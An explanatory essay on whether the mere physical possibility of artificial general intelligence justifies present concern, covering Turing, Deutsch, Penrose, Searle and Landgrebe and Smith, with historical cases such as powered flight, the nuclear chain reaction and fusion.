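# Whether the possibility of artificial general intelligence makes it a present concern, and what is known about its design

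## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do virtually all the intellectual work a capable human can. Most people who discuss AGI think it doesn't exist yet, though some writers hold that today's systems already qualify. The idea has worried people for as long as computers have existed, because a machine that could do the thinking of a scientist or a general might escape its makers' control or serve someone who means harm. People debate whether the mere possibility of such a machine is a reason to worry about it today, and how much anyone knows about what it would consist of.

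Alan Turing raised both questions in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk of about 20 minutes broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Turing was the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that a broadcast on this highbrow station drew around 90,000 listeners. No recording survives, but Turing's script and a BBC transcript do.

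Near the end of the talk, Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humans, and thought either would be humbling. He said hardly anyone would dispute that pigs or rats could do this, but people no longer worry about it because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. They assume it is millions of years off, if it happens at all. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause for anxiety.

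### An argument without a date

A common argument for worrying about AGI leaves that last consideration out. It runs like this:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they think.
2. What a physical system does, a machine could do.
3. A machine that thinks as well as we do could be dangerous.
4. Therefore we should be concerned now.

In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi reports a closely related argument, that "we had better be concerned now because true AI is coming sooner or later". He dismisses it because he rates the intelligence of current and foreseeable technology at zero, the same as an abacus. Even if he is quite wrong about the technology, the phrase "sooner or later" is a problem for the argument, because AI that is coming soon calls for a different response than AI that is coming much later.

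Lines 1 to 3 are the premises. None of them mentions a date or a rate of progress, and the "could" in lines 2 and 3 concerns what can happen at some unspecified time. The word "now" first appears in the conclusion, and the premises cannot support it. Brains were as physical in 1651 as they are today, and a thinking machine would have been no safer, so a reader of Hobbes could have accepted all three premises and concluded that people ought to be concerned then, about three centuries before the first electronic computers. The same argument could be made about rats today. They have physical brains, evolution has already made one line of mammals clever and could do the same for them, and clever rats might well be dangerous, but nobody concludes that we should be concerned about clever rats now.

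Turing's own argument for line 2 was narrower than line 2 itself. He explained that a digital computer is universal in the sense that, with the right program, it can take the place of any other calculating machine. If a brain is a sort of machine, then a suitable program will make a computer behave like a brain. He acknowledged that an opponent could challenge the assumptions that the brain's behaviour is predictable by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds, and that the computer has enough storage and speed. These objections concern the physical case for AGI, which is a separate matter, and answering them all would not establish when AGI might arrive.

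The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is more careful, and his version shows where the argument needs a date. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it "before long", and that if we do, there will be AI of at least human level. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. He concludes that there will be such AI before long unless a "defeater" intervenes, meaning a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. He stipulates that "before long" means "within centuries". He supports the emulation step by claiming that physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and that our ability to understand and simulate biological machines is growing steadily. The first claim doesn't involve time, and Chalmers doesn't say how fast the ability is growing.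 Prinz (2013), in a reply to the paper, paraphrased the emulation step as something we will manage "eventually", and the logic still holds with that word. He added that human life might end first.

People sympathetic to the premises have given very different dates for advanced AI. Chalmers reports that the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Bostrom (1997) argued from the growth of processor speed that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. The computer scientist Kevin Korb thinks 500 years is a more reasonable estimate for the software project of emulating a brain, though he admits he might have said the same of the Internet had he been writing in Turing's time. Chalmers himself put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at better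 than even, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These dates depend on views about chips, software and neuroscience, and the fact that brains are physical does not help one choose between them.

So the argument needs another premise to reach line 4. A date of arrival would be enough, or a probability of arrival by some date. A claim about lead time, the time that useful preparation takes, might also be enough, since a danger fifty years away is a present concern if preparing for it takes sixty. Chalmers appeals to the size of the stakes. He thinks that if there is even a small chance of machines that go on to design ever better machines, we would do well to consider what forms this might take and whether we can influence it. Each of these premises needs its own evidence.

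### What "possible" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "possible", because a person who calls AGI possible may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | An example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The idea contains no contradiction | A spaceship that outruns light. One can describe it consistently, though relativity rules it out |
| Physical possibility | No law of nature forbids the thing | A crewed voyage to the nearest star. It breaks no law, and nobody can build the ship |
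| Technical feasibility | People could build it with knowledge and resources that they have or can soon get | A second Great Pyramid. Engineers could put one up, and there is no reason to expect one by 2040 |
| Likelihood by a stated time | The thing will probably happen by then | Illness tomorrow, for someone who already feels unwell today |

The illness example comes from Floridi's 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, where he used it against people who believe that a superintelligence is on its way. He complained that they ask whether a superintelligence could develop. He agreed that it could, but only in the sense that he could be a butterfly dreaming of being human. He considered this a "mere logical possibility", immensely different from what a man means when he feels a cold coming on and says he could be ill.

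This objection is fair against anyone who concludes that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon merely because the idea involves no contradiction. But it understates the argument from brains. Brains show that matter can be intelligent, which is evidence about what the laws of nature allow, and there is no comparable example of a butterfly that dreams of writing philosophy essays.

Floridi's own argument has a gap in the same place. He calls true AI "utterly implausible" because "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", given how little we understand our own brains, and he infers that any concern about superintelligence is laughable. Even if he was right about the state of engineering in 2015, his claim covers only what was technically feasible then. To conclude that there is no cause for concern, he needs a premise about how long the ignorance will last and another that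 nobody can build what they do not understand, and he argues for neither.

The same slide occurs in book-length arguments. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith maintain that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. In his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport replies that they have shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. He also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. His distinction could be finer, since physical possibility falls between the two kinds he names. But his objection to the word "never" holds, because a limit on current mathematics restricts only what people can build now and perhaps for some time after.

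### What it would be to know how the machine works

A person can be sure that AGI is physically possible without knowing how it would be designed. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) makes a related point against writers who think that AI has already reached human level. They say that intelligence can exist in different substrates, or underlying materials, and need not copy the layout of the human mind. Feser does not deny this but finds it unhelpful, because someone who insisted that a stone was intelligent could say the same. Many materials might support intelligence, but that does not establish which arrangements of them would think.

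In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer lacks paper and would not know what to put on it anyway. Paper stood for computer storage, and Turing treated the shortage as a technical or financial problem. He guessed that the job needed a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. An ordinary phone now has thousands of times that capacity. Not knowing what to write was the more fundamental difficulty. He thought it was the wisest reason for refusing to call computers brains, and he agreed with people who refused for that reason.

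But "knowing what to write" can mean several things. The least demanding is having a test for recognising the machine once it exists. In Turing's test, an examiner asks questions and tries to tell from the typewritten answers whether a person or a machine is replying. In his opinion, a programmed machine would probably make this extremely difficult by the end of the twentieth century. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected and demanded a mastery of human language. If chess had remained the standard, machines would have met it in the 1990s without being able to do much else. A definition can also serve as a rough test. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains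 in practically every field, and points out that this leaves open whether it runs on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue.

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do in every case, not only in the cases an examiner tries. The specification for sorting is that, given any list of numbers, the program must return the same numbers in ascending order. A programmer can judge a sorting program by that standard without knowing which of the dozens of sorting methods it uses. "Virtually all the intellectual work a capable human can do" is much less exact. Sensible judges could apply it, but they could disagree about whether a system meets it.

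Another kind of knowledge is knowing a procedure, a series of steps that reliably produces the thing. Brewers had a procedure for beer thousands of years before anybody discovered that yeast was alive. Turing used the example of gardening: a person can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination. A year earlier, Turing (1950) wrote that it is probably possible to rear a complete person from a single skin cell, but that we would not be inclined to call this constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers to his game. Yet he was willing to admit a machine whose engineers had developed it by experiment and could not satisfactorily describe how it worked.

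Those engineers would lack a design, a description of the parts and how they work together that is complete enough to build from. A watchmaker has this for a watch. She can say what each wheel is for and what will go wrong if she takes it out. An inventor does not always move from a test to a specification, then to a procedure, then to a design. The brewers had a procedure without a design, and a mathematician can write down a specification that no known procedure meets. When two people disagree about whether anyone "knows how to build" an AGI, they may be thinking of different items among these four.

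### How a language model comes about

Turing said little about how anyone would program a machine to think, beyond his belief that the process should be closely related to teaching. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are made by a procedure that loosely fits this description. Engineers begin with a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set at random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text as tokens (words and pieces of words), and the network returns a probability for every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly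 would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or facts of geography, but predicting text well often depends on them, so training favors parameter settings that partly capture them. A second round of training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then let it produce its own, score them (with human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as running the computer code it has written) and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. After that they usually freeze the parameters, so ordinary use does not change them. The developers chose the layout of the network, the text and the scoring, but they did not write the rules by which the finished model answers a question, and they cannot simply read those rules off the parameters.

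## Whether a general artificial intelligence is physically possible

The simplest case for the physical possibility of AGI is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and does all the intellectual work a capable human can. It consists of ordinary atoms, and nobody has found a force or substance in it that physicists do not know from elsewhere. So the laws of nature allow at least one arrangement of matter to be generally intelligent, and the known laws apply equally to a brain that grew in a womb and an identical one assembled in a factory. The brain is therefore an existence proof of general intelligence, though it does not show how to build one. A person who believes that thinking requires an immaterial soul can reject this argument, but none of the critics below makes that objection.

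*Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post about the physicist David Deutsch, notes that pointing to the brain could be enough to establish that AGI is possible, whereas Deutsch appeals to the universality of computation. His appeal has a purpose, because a factory-made brain would be a machine only in a loose sense, and people who worry about AGI usually have computers in mind. Even if some arrangement of matter can think, it takes a further argument to show that a computer with the right program can.

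### From Turing machines to physical systems

That argument starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other by reading that machine's table from its own tape. The thesis is that a universal Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with pencil, paper and unlimited time. Some well-defined problems are beyond it. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

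The Church-Turing thesis concerns procedures, and it isn't obvious that a brain follows one. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a stronger principle about physical objects, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes it a black box that no experiment could tell apart from the system, so that when both are prepared in matching ways, measurements on them give the same results with the same probabilities. The computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

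An ordinary digital computer does not meet this standard. In classical physics, a pendulum can hang at any of a continuum of angles. There are too few finite strings of symbols to describe each angle uniquely, so the computer can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose own states vary continuously. He argued that it can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one in which measurements can distinguish only a limited number of states. Given whole numbers, however, it computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine.

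Applied to the brain, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So some program would make a universal computer behave as a capable person's brain does.
4. A computer that behaves in this way can do that person's intellectual work.

The argument depends mostly on line 2, which is a conjecture about nature. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that "AGI must be possible" because universality is a deep property of the laws of physics. He was more guarded in 1985, when he argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle but wrote that the question whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He described a possible counterexample, a physical device that could tell within a set time whether any given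 program will stop. Logic does not forbid such a device. The 2012 claim is therefore only as well supported as present physics, but that support is still fairly strong, since nobody has found a physical process that does what no Turing machine can.

The argument doesn't require perfect simulation either. A brain keeps thinking through a mild fever, a cup of coffee and the loss of some of its cells, so a good approximation of a brain ought to think too. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can approximate any finite quantum system to any desired accuracy.

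### What "in principle" leaves out

In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch claims that a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given "enough time and memory". In practice, the time required matters a great deal. For example, Deutsch (2019) points out in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, but the tree is far too big to search exhaustively. A phone with enough time and memory could in principle play perfect chess, but no phone or supercomputer does.

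In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch observes that a person can also carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so a human brain has at least that machine's computational power. By this reasoning, a person could run a language model by hand, but it would be extremely slow. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first token.

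Simulating matter particle by particle takes even more computation. The general method for describing a quantum system on an ordinary computer needs about 2^n numbers for n particles with two states each, and at n = 300 that exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth, but nobody can build one with anywhere near as many parts as a brain.

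The principle also doesn't supply the program. It guarantees only that a suitable one exists among the infinitely many that a computer could run. Similarly, every provable theorem has a proof somewhere among the possible strings of letters, but knowing this doesn't help a mathematician find it.

The brain works in real time inside a skull, so general intelligence cannot require astronomical resources in every medium. This does not establish that a computer people could build would think at a useful speed, because a computer is not made of brain tissue, and universality applies to computers of unlimited size. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that intelligence depends on features of the brain coarser than the motion of every particle, such as the signals that pass between neurons. The assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the laws of physics alone.

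### Penrose and Searle

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could simulate everything the brain does. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he argued from Gödel's theorem. For any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their insight cannot come from running any set of rules. He infers that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce.

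The usual reply is that a mathematician can see the truth of the statement only if she can see that the rules are consistent, and she would have no way of seeing that about her own brain if it ran a vast and untidy program. A quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine, so ordinary quantum effects in the brain wouldn't help Penrose. He needs physics that is not yet known. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch says that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation find such proposals implausible as an account of what is special about human brains, but he doesn't give the reasons. Even if Penrose is right, he has ruled out only intelligent computers, because a different sort of machine might exploit the unknown physics.

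The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding. In a thought experiment from 1980, he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Searle thought brains were biological machines, and he allowed that an artifact with the right causal powers could think.

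Searle's Chinese room story grants from the start that the answers are as good as a person's, so it is not an argument that a computer would fail at anything a person can do. According to Deutsch, Searle also complained that people once used steam engines and telegraph systems as metaphors for the mind, and that the computer is just the latest. Deutsch replied that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor. That reply supports the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, but it does not answer the Chinese room, because Searle can accept the simulation and deny that it understands. Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, but a simulated mathematician would produce real proofs, and a simulated strategist would produce plans that real people could carry out. AGI is defined here by the intellectual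 work it can do, so it could exist, and be dangerous, even if Searle is right that nobody in the room understands Chinese.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend their book's conclusion that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They are strict materialists and accept that the brain is physical. But they argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of what would have to be modelled to achieve AGI.

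Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, with complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no stable phase space (no fixed set of possible states). A human being in a natural and social environment is such a system. They accept that people can model parts of it, and count language models as partial models that do well on syntax. But they deny that anyone can model the whole system, and they think intelligence depends on all of it.

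The mathematical core of their case is the non-ergodic process. In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of a single history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, one die rolled ten thousand times gives about the same average as ten thousand dice rolled once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the average over time never settles, so what an observer sees depends on where the process started and what has happened since.

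Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so wealth averaged over all gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a single gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and a good round followed by a bad one multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who began with $100 have about $13,000 each on average, while the typical gambler has about 52 cents. Roughly one in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners raise the average.

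This matters for machine learning because a training program can measure only the average error on the examples it has, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model and each yᵢ is the right answer for xᵢ. The developer cares about the expected error on the cases the model will be used on. The training error is a good guide to this expected error if both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. If the world has changed in between, a small training error does not guarantee a small error in use. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that human life always changes in this way, and that no sample of past human behaviour is therefore adequate.

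Defenders of neural networks sometimes respond with a theorem from around 1990, which shows that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this doesn't answer their objection. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on finite data will find them, and it assumes that the function being approximated is fixed.

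The gamble, however, is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because it is non-ergodic and yet anyone can model it completely. A few lines of code will simulate it, and the arithmetic above gives the average, the typical result and the share of winners. They say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. That may be so, but then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, not on non-ergodicity, and they would have to show that human thought and its surroundings have too few patterns for a machine to exploit. The success of their own "partial models" counts against this. They also count all of inanimate nature as complex, including a shaken bottle of water, yet engineers design ships and pipelines without a complete model of water.

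### Their objections to Deutsch's principle

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections to the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. One is that the principle is only a conjecture, and that modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature, suited mostly to idealised settings. Deutsch conceded in 1985 that the principle was unproven. But this shows only that the possibility of AGI is unproven, whereas Landgrebe and Smith need to show that AGI is impossible. For that they would need some reason to think that the brain violates the principle, as Penrose tries to give.

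They also object that the principle guarantees a simulation only if the equations and the starting state are already known. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure that, and probably nobody ever will. This is a good objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but it has much less force against building an intelligent machine, because intelligence does not depend on those details. The exact state of the particles differs from person to person and changes in each person over the course of a day, while people remain intelligent.

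Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a good weather simulation can produce realistic storms that form, move and die out as real ones do, even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Oxford on a given afternoon next year. Small errors in the starting data grow too fast for that. Similarly, a machine that does intellectual work needs to produce good thinking, without having to reproduce the thoughts a particular person would have had. People don't need to predict an open environment to be intelligent either. An exact simulation of a capable brain, given eyes, ears and someone to talk to, would cope with surprises about as well as the original.

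Human learners face shifting data too. A doctor who qualified in 2010 had never seen a case of Covid-19 and had no guarantee that her training would apply to one. She still treated patients in 2020, by drawing on what she knew about other viruses and learning as she went. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and this is what they mean by intelligence. So shifting data alone cannot make intelligence impossible for a physical system that learns from a finite past. They also need the premise that no engineer could ever build the brain's way of coping into a machine, whether by programming or by training.

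Landgrebe and Smith do assert this. They do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, either unaided or with the help of optimisation algorithms like those that produce language models. Their best reason is that much practical intelligence operates below consciousness, so no training data for it could ever exist. This is a real difficulty for a system that learns only from records of what people have said and done. It is less of one for a system that learns by trying things and receiving a score, because people can judge whether an attempt went well without writing down how to do it. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any question of a few dozen words is a new sequence and language models often answer such questions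 correctly. If they mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, they need to explain how new a problem has to be before machines fail on it. About half of their paper concerns defects in the benchmarks developers use to measure AI, and they grant that such defects do not establish that AGI is impossible.

So their thesis, though mathematical, is that people will never have the knowledge to build an intelligent machine. They name no law of nature that such a machine would break. Rapaport's objection to the "never" in their book applies to this thesis too. A related argument, that learning a human-like mind from data would take more computation than anyone could ever have, also concerns what people can build. Either argument might be right about particular methods, and Landgrebe and Smith give good reason to distrust a system that has done well only on data resembling its training set.

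### Possible, with no sign of its coming

Deutsch agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody knows how to program an AGI, but unlike them, he thinks people can find out. In the Oxford Martin School essay he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. A summary of a later talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists his view that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. These claims are consistent because he bases the possibility of AGI on the laws of physics, and his view that there is no sign of it being imminent on the state of human understanding.

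Language models have not changed his mind. In the Sana interview he estimates that they let him write perhaps twice as fast, and he hopes they will improve further, but he thinks they are developing in almost the opposite direction from AGI. He holds that brains, chess engines and language models all have the same computational power and differ only in their programs, and that an AGI would be the one kind of program that nobody understands "even in principle". He would count a published theory explaining what general intelligence is as a sign of progress, but not anything a machine did.

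Deutsch has also said what would persuade him that an AGI had arrived. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates his conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to 24 September 2025. Altman proposed that a future model might solve quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. So a machine's performance could persuade him after the fact, though he doesn't expect to predict AGI by watching what machines do.

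Deutsch wrote in 2019 that AGIs "could be very dangerous", in the same way that humans are. He rejects the idea that faster hardware would make them uniquely dangerous, since people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking.

It is unclear how reassuring the lack of any sign of AGI should be. In 2012 Deutsch thought it plausible that we were only one idea away from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for achieving it must lie in the relatively small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This doesn't quite follow, because those differences might be only what has to be added to an ape's brain, which a programmer doesn't start with. But if Deutsch is right that one idea could be enough, somebody could have it next month, and the lack of any sign today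 would be weak evidence that they won't.

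## Why physical possibility does not give a date

If the laws of physics allow AGI, it might be one idea away, as Deutsch suggested, or it might need a hundred ideas that take until 2500. The history of other inventions doesn't narrow this down much, because people have often known, or had good reason to believe, that something was physically possible and then waited anywhere from a few years to several centuries for it.

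### Powered flight

In 1822 a Mr Lee asked Thomas Jefferson whether people could devise a means of flying. In his reply, printed in American Heritage's *Man Fly?* (2024), Jefferson wrote that a means of steering through the air was "against no law of Nature" and therefore possible, as birds showed. But he thought that doing it mechanically would take some principle not yet generally known, and he said he could give no real opinion. His argument from birds has the same form as the argument from brains. It was sound, but the first powered flight came 81 years later.

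Others had reached the same conclusion. Leonardo da Vinci remarked in about 1505 that birds work by mathematical law and that people can reproduce them, according to Aviation Quotations, a private compilation. According to NASA's *The Wind and Beyond* (2023), his understanding of flight came three centuries too early for practical use. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that families would soon travel by air with their belongings.

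In Cayley's day the obvious obstacle was that steam engines were far too heavy for the power they produced. By 1901 the main difficulty was balance and steering. In an essay in *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur Wright divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering, and considered the first two largely solved. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground in 1893, but it crashed because its operators could not balance and steer it. Wilbur thought the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody overcame this problem, since all the other difficulties were minor.

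The brothers overcame it by twisting the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and by adding a movable rudder to stop the twisting from swinging the machine round. They also discovered that engineers understood wings less well than Wilbur had supposed. The accepted formula for lift was L = C × k × S × V², where S is the wing's area, V is the airspeed, k is a constant for air pressure, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they came to suspect the accepted values of both C and k, as Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* explains. They measured nearly 50 wing shapes themselves, made almost 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902, and worked out their own theory of propellers because marine engineers had only rules of thumb. On 17 December 1903 their powered machine made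 four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was accepting a medal and may have embellished the story. But hardly anyone in 1901 knew more about what human flight still required, and the brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

### The nuclear chain reaction

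On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to a report in *The Times* quoted by Today in Science History. He was right about the method he was discussing, which was firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so very few shots succeed. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares generating power this way to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory and using it as fuel.

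According to the traditional account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different method the next day, while crossing a London street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could set off another reaction. If each reaction leads to k more on average, the nth generation contains kⁿ reactions. At k = 2, the 80th generation contains about 10²⁴ reactions, enough for a bomb, whereas at k = 0.9 the chain soon dies out.

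Szilard did not know of any element that behaved like this. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that most of the patent Szilard filed in 1934 describes a device that would not have worked. In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth in a chain that cannot grow. The example also needs a particle made of two neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Szilard suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction absorbs energy. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time.

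The missing discovery was fission, made in December 1938 when the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, three teams confirmed in March 1939 that each absorbed neutron releases about two more. After that the obstacles were practical. Szilard and Enrico Fermi needed a material that would slow the neutrons down so that they would be more likely to split uranium. Szilard proposed graphite, but the experiment needed perhaps 50 tons of it and 5 tons of uranium, costing around $35,000, and neither the Army nor the Navy would pay. The government eventually supported the work, and the first sustained chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea and four years after the discovery of fission.

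The date depended a good deal on luck. Fermi split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. If he had realised, the engineering could have begun more than four years earlier.

### Fusion power

Fusion power had a better start than either of these. By the late 1930s physicists had worked out that the sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, and on 1 November 1952 the United States produced a large amount of fusion energy on Earth by exploding the first hydrogen bomb. Fission took nine years to go from the first bomb in 1945 to a power station that supplied a grid, but no fusion plant has supplied one almost 74 years after the first hydrogen bomb.

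The delay is mostly because the reaction is hard to control. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which in a reactor means a temperature of around 100 million degrees. A hydrogen bomb reaches such temperatures by setting off a fission bomb beside the fuel, and needs them for only a tiny fraction of a second. A power station must reach them repeatedly, or maintain them for long periods, without losing too much heat or wrecking itself.

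Engineers measure progress in fusion by Q, the energy fusion releases divided by the energy they put into the fuel. Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* credits the National Ignition Facility in California with the first ignition, in 2022. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a fuel capsule and its surroundings, and fusion released about 3, a Q of roughly 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

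That facility was still the only one to have achieved net fusion energy in August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that expects its own machine, SPARC, to be next. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported in July 2026 that SPARC was about 80% complete and had no new completion date. The company promised commercial power in the 2030s while announcing new investment, which is a reason to be cautious about the promise. CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* gave late 2027 as the planned start for SPARC, and noted that some experts think it will be many years before anyone can sustain fusion long enough to power a grid. If the company keeps to its schedule, the power station will come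 about eighty years after the bomb.

### Self-reproducing machines

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Bacteria copy themselves, so it is physically possible, but a machine that builds from a description seemed to face a logical problem. It would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

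Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. One part of his machine reads a description and builds whatever it describes. Another part copies the description without reading it, and a controller runs the two in turn. Given a description of these three parts, the machine builds them, copies the description, and adds the copy to the new machine. He worked this out in detail for an imaginary grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next generation.

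More than 75 years later, nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and chips and assemble everything. A machine that fully copied itself would have to make every part it contains and every tool needed to make those parts, which at present takes mines, refineries, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars each. Von Neumann had an existence proof and an abstract design, which is more than anyone is known to have for AGI, but they did not show when such a machine would be built.

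### If possibility were enough

The length of these delays also depends on where one starts counting. People could always see from birds that flight was possible, but achieving it took about 400 years from Leonardo's remark, 81 from Jefferson's letter, and two from Wilbur's pessimistic estimate.

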